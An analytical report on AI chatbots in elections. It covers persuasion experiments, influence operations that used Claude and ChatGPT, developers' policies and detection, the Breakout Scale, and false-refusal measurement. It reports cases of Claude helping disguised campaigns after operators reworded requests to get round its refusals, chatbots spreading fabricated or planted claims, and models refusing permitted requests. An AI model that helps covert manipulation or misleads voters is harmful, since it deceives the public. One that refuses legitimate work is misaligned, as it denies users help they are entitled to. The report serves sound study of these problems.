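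Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions about it, and they expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions, and a company could have a larger effect by also training a model to persuade.

The experiment simulates a company that steers its own users, which a usage policy would not prevent because the company writes the policy. The experiment is less informative about a campaign that sends voters a chatbot to argue openly. Such a campaign would still have to hold people's attention, which Rand considers difficult, Waldron reports. Few people choose to argue about politics with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited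 by Velez and colleagues.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

OpenAI's targeting rule bars political arguments tailored to particular audiences, even when they are truthful. If tailored arguments are much more persuasive than general ones, the rule prevents real harm. Otherwise, a campaigner who gets a refusal can send everyone the general version and persuade almost as many people.

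The best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to individuals comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher when they faced GPT-4 with this data than when they faced a human without it. GPT-4 without the data had no statistically clear advantage over humans.

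That result doesn't settle whether the personal data helped, which requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) changed the value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. The data still seemed to raise the odds by 49 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a 3 per cent reduction to a 128 per cent increase, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

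Studies also disagree about whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes seven small studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits, including political appeals, were effective. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between GPT-4 messages tailored to individual users and untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

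The British experiments of 2025 deserve the most weight because they were much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including special training, and found an average gain of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of an average chat. No method gained more than 1 point. Personal information probably added little because any conversation is already personal. A voter who objects that a policy will raise her rent gets an answer about rent, whether or not the model knows her age. In the GPT-4 debates, the model could write only a sentence or two at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

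On this evidence, the undecided 41-year-old father in OpenAI's example would find a tailored case against Candidate X hardly more convincing than the general arguments he is allowed to have. The refusal therefore deprives him of little, but it also prevents little harm. The same is true of OpenAI's ban on sending different emails to different groups of voters. The added harm from back-and-forth conversations with thousands of people is a much bigger concern.

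The targeting rule is easier to defend in cases like the letter about John's insecurities, because playing on a neighbour's private fears wrongs him whether or not it changes his vote. The experiments did not test that kind of manipulation. They mostly used ordinary facts such as age and party, while a company with years of someone's private chats would know far more. OpenAI could keep the rule for messages that exploit a weakness and drop it for a truthful leaflet about pensions.

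### Facts, falsehoods and the ban on deception

The most effective strategy in the 2025 British experiments was to give people information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues stopped their model from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

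Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check more than 466,000 claims and judged 81 per cent accurate. They compared the model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate when it was told to rely on information and 78 per cent accurate under other instructions. In the *Nature* study, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts.

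The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the British team told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of true claims and starts inventing others.

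Anthropic now relies mostly on its ban on deception, but these results suggest that an honest campaign chatbot could win over nearly as many people as a deceptive one. The ban is still worth having, because voters who choose a candidate based on an invented statistic have been misled, even if a true one would have had the same effect. But a volunteer who asks Claude for persuasive talking points may get false ones without wanting them. Refusing the request wouldn't solve that problem, and it would be better for the model to make fewer claims and cite a source for each.

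Experiments on opinion do not measure the harm of the false polling notice, which works whatever voters think of the candidates.

### Real elections from 2024 to 2026

The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 American election, though it warned that the data were poor. Commentators had billed 2024 as the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the election-related and political misinformation that its fact-checkers identified during the year's major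 elections.

The 2025 experiments in Canada and Poland show how chatbots could influence voters there, but not whether they affected either result. A real case came in Ireland that October, when a fake news bulletin released days before the presidential election showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She still won with about 63 per cent of the vote, but her margin was so large that the fake could have kept a few thousand supporters at home without anyone noticing.

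Campaigns used far more AI in the American midterms of 3 November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made adverts with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. These totals measure spending, not whether the adverts worked better than ordinary ones.

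People who asked chatbots about politics mostly wanted facts, according to research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University that Bode and Groome (2026) describe in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries in his collections were political. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also reports a preference for information over recommendations. Bode and Groome describe another audit, in which answers about how, when and where to vote were generally accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but less often in Spanish.

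Those errors may matter more than persuasion. If each of the 80,000 chatbot users in the worked example asked one question about voting, between 4,000 and 6,400 would get a wrong answer. Most of them would find out in time or make a mistake that didn't keep their vote from counting, but more people would be misinformed than the 1,600 who might switch sides under the same generous assumptions about use. Chatbots can also repeat other people's lies. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Users don't ask for anything harmful in either case, so a refusal rule aimed at manipulators would not help.

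The lack of a visible effect in any of these elections is weak evidence that AI had none. Nobody can rerun an election without chatbots to compare the results. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, ten times the first estimate in the table, so it could not detect an effect of that size. Researchers cannot see private chats and often fail to recognise AI-made adverts, which is why the Wesleyan researchers call their count "almost certainly" too low. Developers' refusals may also have prevented some of the harm, in which case the lack of a visible effect is partly a result of the rules working. It does count against the most dramatic prediction, since a swing of ten points across a whole country would be hard to miss.

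### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework and the EU code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations and its Model Spec.

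The evidence since then supports OpenAI on severity. An effect of a fraction of a point can decide a close election, but it isn't as severe as a biological weapon. The weakness of the decision is that a company can't detect from usage rules when its models have become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and they attribute the gain to changes in later training. They would expect a smaller gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. A developer that doesn't test for persuasion before release could make such a change without noticing.

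The European Union took the opposite course three months later, in July 2025, when it published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. It is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it and so agreed to assess in Europe a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. The EU's description of the risk mentions both long exchanges with a chatbot and personalised targeting, but the experiments justify far more concern about long exchanges.

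Neither OpenAI's rules nor the EU's risk assessments would stop a campaign that runs its own model. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open-weight Llama model, which can run on a laptop, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama model is well below the size at which the EU's code requires an assessment.

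## Disinformation and covert influence campaigns

Most of the text in an influence operation would be harmless if its real author signed it. An operator might ask a chatbot to rewrite a news story for readers in another country, translate a speech, draft a job contract or write a program that posts videos on a schedule. Honest users ask for the same things every day. The deception begins after the chat, when the operator publishes the story under the name of a made-up reporter on a website that hides who pays for it.

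Some operators reveal the deception in their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Kenyan user who ordered political tweets from Claude in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Claude could have refused because of that instruction, but it wrote the tweets. The user had the same template for advertising retail brands, and without the instruction to make the tweets look spontaneous, the orders would have looked like routine marketing work.

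In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing a report is an ordinary request, but OpenAI's investigators learned far more from those reports than they could have from the refused plan. A model can refuse only what an operator describes openly, so developers depend on usage policies and account investigations for the rest.

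### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic's current policy has a section on deceptive campaigns that deals mainly with who is behind a message. Anthropic bars customers from:

- creating fake personas, accounts, news outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from, how many people share a view, or whether they are dealing with a human;
- hiding who sponsors content that is meant to influence the public or officials;
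- spreading content through supposedly independent outlets to hide its common source;
- seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin, such as sites that pose as unconnected and confirm each other's claims;
- building tools for such campaigns, or selling them as a service.

These clauses apply even when the content is true. An accurate article about Congolese mining breaks the policy if it appears on a fake local news site. So does an accurate opinion piece that a mining company secretly pays for. Anthropic can therefore enforce these clauses without deciding whether a political claim is misleading, which is the main difficulty in enforcing its election rule on false information.

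The clauses could also apply to people most readers would defend, such as an Iranian dissident who misleads readers about the author by publishing under an invented name to stay out of prison. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its rule on impersonation, but not pen names. A sensible reviewer would take no action against the dissident, but the policy doesn't guarantee that.

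OpenAI covers the same conduct in a few words. Its usage policy forbids manipulating people through "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and separately forbids foreign or domestic election interference. Its elections page adds deception about the origin of AI-generated content. Neither list names hidden sponsors, networks of outlets or the seeding of AI sources. "Deceit" is broad enough to include all of them, so an operator banned for any of them would have little reason to complain, but an honest public relations firm learns much less from OpenAI's list about what it may do.

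OpenAI's wider ban on campaigning is easier to enforce in some cases. The company could close the Kenyan user's account for mass-producing campaign messages even if every tweet named its sponsor, whereas Anthropic allows open campaigning and would need evidence of concealment. Both companies can also act on a user's location. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia and Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, so an operator there who uses a VPN to disguise their location breaks the rules just by connecting.

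### From a repeated template to a ban

Repetition is often the first sign of an influence campaign. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Over about 100 batches, it produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. A hundred identical batches are hard to explain innocently, though one alone might pass for fiction or a classroom exercise. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators can find this pattern by comparing many sessions.

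Investigators then look for other accounts and websites run by the same operator. The Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account through their shared hosting. In August 2026, an OpenAI inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a Russian-run website with misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favourably.

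A developer's own data doesn't show what an operator does with text after copying it out of the chat, while social networks usually notice an operation only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic therefore checks its findings against public posts, data from other companies and press reports. It also receives tips from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic, and the Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on its own platform.

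Investigators often rely on operators' carelessness to find out who is responsible. Three Iranian users disguised their locations and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told the chatbot who they worked for and what their roles were. Anthropic linked them to three state propaganda institutions. People who use a chatbot for office work expose internal documents that investigators could otherwise get only from a leak.

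Anthropic closes the accounts and builds automatic detection based on the operator's habits. It also shares indicators, traces such as web domains and account names that help other companies find the rest of a network. This matters because a banned operator may just move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back a year after OpenAI exposed it, using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the offenders the company bans appear to use several models.

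Detecting these campaigns requires a company to examine private conversations. Repetition alone is weak evidence of deceit, since an honest marketing agency may also order posts in batches of 50. Reviewers need some sign of concealment, such as instructions to invent authors or remove the name of a state news agency, before they can reasonably close an account.

### How the Breakout Scale works

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the reach of an influence operation on a six-category scale. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed it for researchers who investigate campaigns while they are still running. Nimmo now leads such investigations at OpenAI.

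| Category | How far the content has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
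| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures amplify it | WikiLeaks' offer to host Democratic Party emails stolen by Russian military intelligence in 2016 |
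| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the emails came out |

The last two examples come from the same email operation because a rating describes one moment, and an operation can move up or down the scale. Outsiders can observe how far an operation spreads but mostly can't observe whether it changes opinions, so the scale measures only spread. Nimmo warns that a politician may repeat a campaign's message in a debate and have it rejected.

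Even an operation that gets people onto the streets may achieve little. In May 2016 Russian operators secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people attended the anti-Muslim rally, and about 60 protested against it. Nobody was hurt. Researchers don't know what the operators wanted, so they can't tell whether the rallies succeeded.

Companies don't always apply the categories strictly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms. But Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, so the operation belongs in Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

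A more serious limitation is that some operators don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but fails for those that build relationships with individuals. Anthropic describes one such operation, which it linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, the same as a spam network with no readers, although a leaked profile could put someone in prison.

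OpenAI rated the public posts from an operation it called "Vague Focus" at the low end of Category Two. It said it had too little evidence to rate the operation's attempts to deceive individuals.

### A French agency, a Turkish platform and a Central African radio station

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. According to the report, a network of 70 news sites belonged to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

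Claude wrote some of these articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different readers. Anthropic describes no refusals in this case. The prompts specified a fixed format, an exact length and three or four links per article, and any website with a small budget could have written them. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because most of the articles it identified drew little visible engagement and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own accounts.

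The agency's politics changed with the audience, which suggests that it worked for whoever paid. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo but could not confirm who they were. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, though the 318 articles on the subject are less than 4 per cent of the total. The Congolese page is better evidence of that focus. It was the network's most popular page in its first weeks, and most of its early followers were fake personas tied to the country.

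Anthropic traced the operation aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which it says sold the platform to clients as a service. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build software that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software also used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies over race, religion and royalty. Claude rewrote articles for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, some of them taken from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with the attribution removed.

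Claude refused several of this operator's requests in whole or in part. It identified one dossier of invented allegations as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operator toned down the language and continued, and Claude still helped build the software, though the code also gave grounds for refusal. An honest agency may need software to manage many accounts, but it has little reason to make new accounts look established or to hide them from a social network's checks.

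The operator's own software recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached real communities, so this operation was also Category Two. The operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

The Central African operation reached far more people. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out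 that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names but kept using them.

Claude did refuse when the operator, hoping to provoke action by the security forces, asked it to name real people as militants. This was probably the most valuable refusal in the nine cases, since the danger was plain from the request and the people named could have been arrested or killed. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, which were still propaganda but presumably less dangerous to any particular person.

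Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. On a strict reading of Nimmo's scale, the operation's own station is the content's starting point, so only its spread to other outlets counts as a breakout. The station's listeners heard the propaganda regardless of how the broadcasts are classified, and they would have heard some version of it without Claude, since the station had been on the air for years.

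### Fake experts and invented reporters

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that got their material into real news outlets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five, and that it was the first campaign at that level OpenAI had disrupted.

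The Russian operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and sometimes to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired local people, who wrote much of what it published and seem to have done honest research without knowing who employed them. A model could not have refused to write those studies, because people wrote them, and the studies may have been sound.

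The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them using it to make campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. It makes much more sense for a chatbot to refuse requests for these than requests for internal reports. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

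The operators also claimed to have emailed schools while posing as an education office in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for wartime massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI warned against trusting the operators' reports of success because they sometimes claimed responsibility for things that had happened without them.

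The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the invented names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It rated the articles Category Four. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered, and OpenAI rated these Category Two.

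Editing an opinion article for a writer whose first language isn't English is a useful service, and ChatGPT couldn't check that the writer existed. The editors who accepted the articles could have asked for a video call or looked for earlier work, though Bot Mutiny notes that one site, Daily Kos, published a persona's writing in a community section that staff do not review beforehand.

OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and that those that got into real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. It considers both October cases closely similar to operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. Such campaigns seem to need people with an audience to spread their messages more than they need an easier way to produce text.

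### Testing multi-turn requests and autonomous campaigns

Opus 4.7 scored 94 per cent in Anthropic's April 2026 tests of step-by-step requests, but that is less reassuring when an operator keeps trying. If each conversation had an independent 6 per cent chance of failure, an operator who started 12 would have a 52 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since operators learn from refusals and monitoring may get the account closed first. But the operations in the September report often ran for hundreds of sessions, which gives them many chances even if the failure rate per conversation is low.

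Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without further human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even those two would still need substantial human direction.

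The gap between the two results shows that refusals are a substantial obstacle when a model is asked to run a whole campaign. A request to invent personas, write their posts and schedule them contains evidence of deception that a request to translate one article lacks. Operators can avoid refusals by giving the model one piece at a time, as most already do. They can also use an open-weight model without safeguards, in which case the second result better indicates what they could achieve.

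### Which cases developers publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose products the operators used. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Nine such cases can show how an operation works, but not how many operations there are or what share of them Claude helps.

None of the nine originated in the United States, although Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had secretly campaigned against China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. Perhaps American operators don't use Claude, or perhaps investigators find the kinds of operations that they and their informants look for. Tips from researchers who study Russia, for example, will naturally lead to Russian operations.

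Commercial interest can affect the choice too. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed accounts, probably from China, that had used its models to write comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which was raising money to build data centres in the United States, was not neutral. OpenAI did not claim that foreigners were behind American opposition to data centres, and it rated the two campaigns in its report Categories One and Two. But publicity about a foreign campaign that almost nobody saw can make genuine local objections look suspect.

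Anthropic publishes web domains, account names and archived posts, so outsiders can check details such as whether 70 news sites share the same hosting, but they can't check the prompts, the refusals or the accounts that investigators reviewed and took no action against. An independent audit of a random sample of cases, including unpublished ones, would be more informative than another set of chosen examples.

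### Little engagement, or an early ban?

Most publicly reported operations drew few real readers. In OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, none scored above Category Two, according to The Record. This may be because these campaigns do little harm, or because developers stop them early. Anthropic says it can stop them early because operators use Claude to prepare a campaign before launching it.

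The dates help to show whether an early ban or low demand better explains each operation's small audience. Malaysia Pulse registered its domain on 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted up to August, so the site had a few months at most to find readers. An early ban may well have limited its audience. The French network was publishing by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so its sites apparently had at least eleven weeks, during which they published thousands of articles. Low demand seems the better explanation for that network, because it had enough time and material for some sign of interest to appear, although Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience.

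Developers could make this comparison much easier by publishing when each operation started, when it first triggered an alert and when it was banned. If operations that had run for longer reached no more people than new ones, early disruption would explain little of the operations' limited reach.

Low engagement is also a poor measure of harm when a campaign needs only a few readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that supplied comments to X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to Rybar. Each account may have had a tiny audience, but a journalist looking for local opinion could mistake a dozen of them for independent voices.

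### Websites written for chatbots to read

The Pravda network consists of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. According to CISO2CISO, the network echoed posts supporting the far-right AfD party before the 2025 German election, in a case that OpenAI reported that June. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the sites published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were so awkward for people to use, the group suspected that they were meant partly for AI systems.

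A developer may collect the seeded articles as training data, or a chatbot with web search may find them when a user asks a question. Many copies of one claim on different sites can look like independent confirmation. Such a network would rate low on the Breakout Scale even if it succeeded, because its sites need few human visitors.

Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network influences chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Its prompts were based on claims the network was spreading, and some imitated a user who wanted disinformation. A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that August found that four chatbots repeated the disinformation in about 5 per cent of their answers and referred to a Pravda site in 8 per cent, often to warn about it.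 The researchers concluded that chatbots mostly used these sites when better ones had nothing on the subject.

If they are right, a false claim about a local matter is more dangerous than a widely known one. Reuters and dozens of fact-checkers will cover a false claim about Ukraine's president, but perhaps nobody will check one about a small-town mayor.

Anthropic's ban on seeding allows it to close the account of anyone who uses Claude to fill such sites. The ban can't stop a network that only copies existing articles, because copying doesn't require a chatbot. A refusal also wouldn't protect someone who later asks an innocent question and gets a planted answer. Developers can help that person by excluding known front sites from search results, checking whether apparently separate sites share a source, and having the chatbot indicate when it has found only one doubtful report.

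## How often chatbots refuse wrongly, in both directions

A missed harm occurs when a chatbot gives help that its developer's policy forbids, as Claude did when it wrote tweets for the Kenyan user who wanted them to pass for spontaneous public opinion. The opposite error, a false refusal, occurs when a chatbot declines a request that its developer's rules allow, such as a curious teenager's question about what happens during intercourse.

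A developer can usually reduce the number of harmful requests that get through by accepting more wrongful refusals, or the reverse. A classifier typically scores each request by how likely it is to be abusive, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent people whose wording looks suspicious. A chatbot that judges requests itself has no such threshold, but its training and standing instructions affect how readily it refuses in much the same way.

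### One million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are abusive, and makes the right decision 99.8 per cent of the time on abusive and legitimate requests alike. It refuses 998 abusive requests and misses two. It also wrongly refuses 1,998 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Only 998 of its 2,996 refusals, about one in three, are correct.

Legitimate requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the system wrongly refuses more requests than it correctly refuses. A balanced test hides this. With 1,000 requests of each kind, the same system would refuse 998 abusive requests and two legitimate ones, so 99.8 per cent of its refusals would be correct. Anthropic's election test, with 300 prompts of each kind, has the same limitation. Testers have good reason to use balanced sets, because a random sample of 1,000 real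 requests might contain only one abusive request. But they need to weight the two error rates by how common each kind of request is in real use.

Moving the threshold changes the results a lot. The middle row below shows the system just described, and the other two rows show invented settings of the same system.

| Threshold | Abusive requests stopped, of 1,000 | Legitimate requests refused, of 999,000 | Share of refusals that are correct |
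|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| Middle | 998 | 1,998 | 33% |
| Strict | 999 | 9,990 | 9% |

The middle setting stops 48 more abusive requests than the lenient one but causes 1,898 more false refusals, about 40 for each extra request stopped. The strict setting stops only one more abusive request than the middle one and causes another 7,992 false refusals. A developer might accept that many to prevent a sexual image of a real child, but accepting them to stop a taunt that the teenager can write without help would be absurd. A single threshold for every category would therefore be wrong for most of them.

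Developers adjust thresholds by subject. Anthropic cut blocks on biology questions by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because too many were mistaken, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company remained more cautious about computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety-test report published with the model in September, says its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless security work "out of an abundance of caution".

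According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained the model so that it can refuse more readily when a system has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. This approach can help because a larger share of refusals will be correct among users who send more abusive requests. If one in ten requests from flagged users is abusive, a system that is right 99.8 per cent of the time will correctly refuse 998 out of 10,000 requests and wrongly refuse 18, so 98 per cent of its refusals will be correct. This only works if the flags are accurate, though, and a forum moderator who pastes in hateful posts all day could easily be flagged by mistake.

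### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers began to measure false refusals systematically in 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), while the unsafe versions are about killing people. Other safe prompts are about historical atrocities, the private lives of fictional characters or discrimination against groups that don't exist.

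With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. The researchers concluded that models were reacting to particular words without taking enough account of what the whole sentence meant. The paired prompts made it possible to identify this, because a model that refuses both versions of the question about killing is responding to the verb.

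XSTest was limited in size because its prompts were handwritten. For OR-Bench (2024), Justin Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked alarming, and had other models check the results. They produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content, violence and deception, plus a smaller set of difficult prompts and 600 truly harmful ones.

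Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. Most of the safer models of 2024 were therefore safer largely because they refused more of everything. The models that checked whether prompts were harmless could share the blind spots of the models being tested, but a few mislabelled prompts are unlikely to explain such a strong correlation.

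### Error rates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic now publishes both error rates. It tests its models on harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports results for the bare model that operators build on and for claude.ai, its own website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response, converted from Anthropic's figures.

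| Model | Missed harms, bare model | False refusals, bare model | Missed harms, claude.ai | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

The website's instructions removed more than nine-tenths of Fable 5.1's missed harms but raised its false refusals from zero to about one in 300. The other three models also missed fewer harms and made more false refusals with the instructions. But a model can still do better than others on both errors, as Fable 5.1 does against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on claude.ai. An operator who builds on the bare model without writing safety instructions gets the 5.33 per cent rate of missed harms, so operators have good reason to write some.

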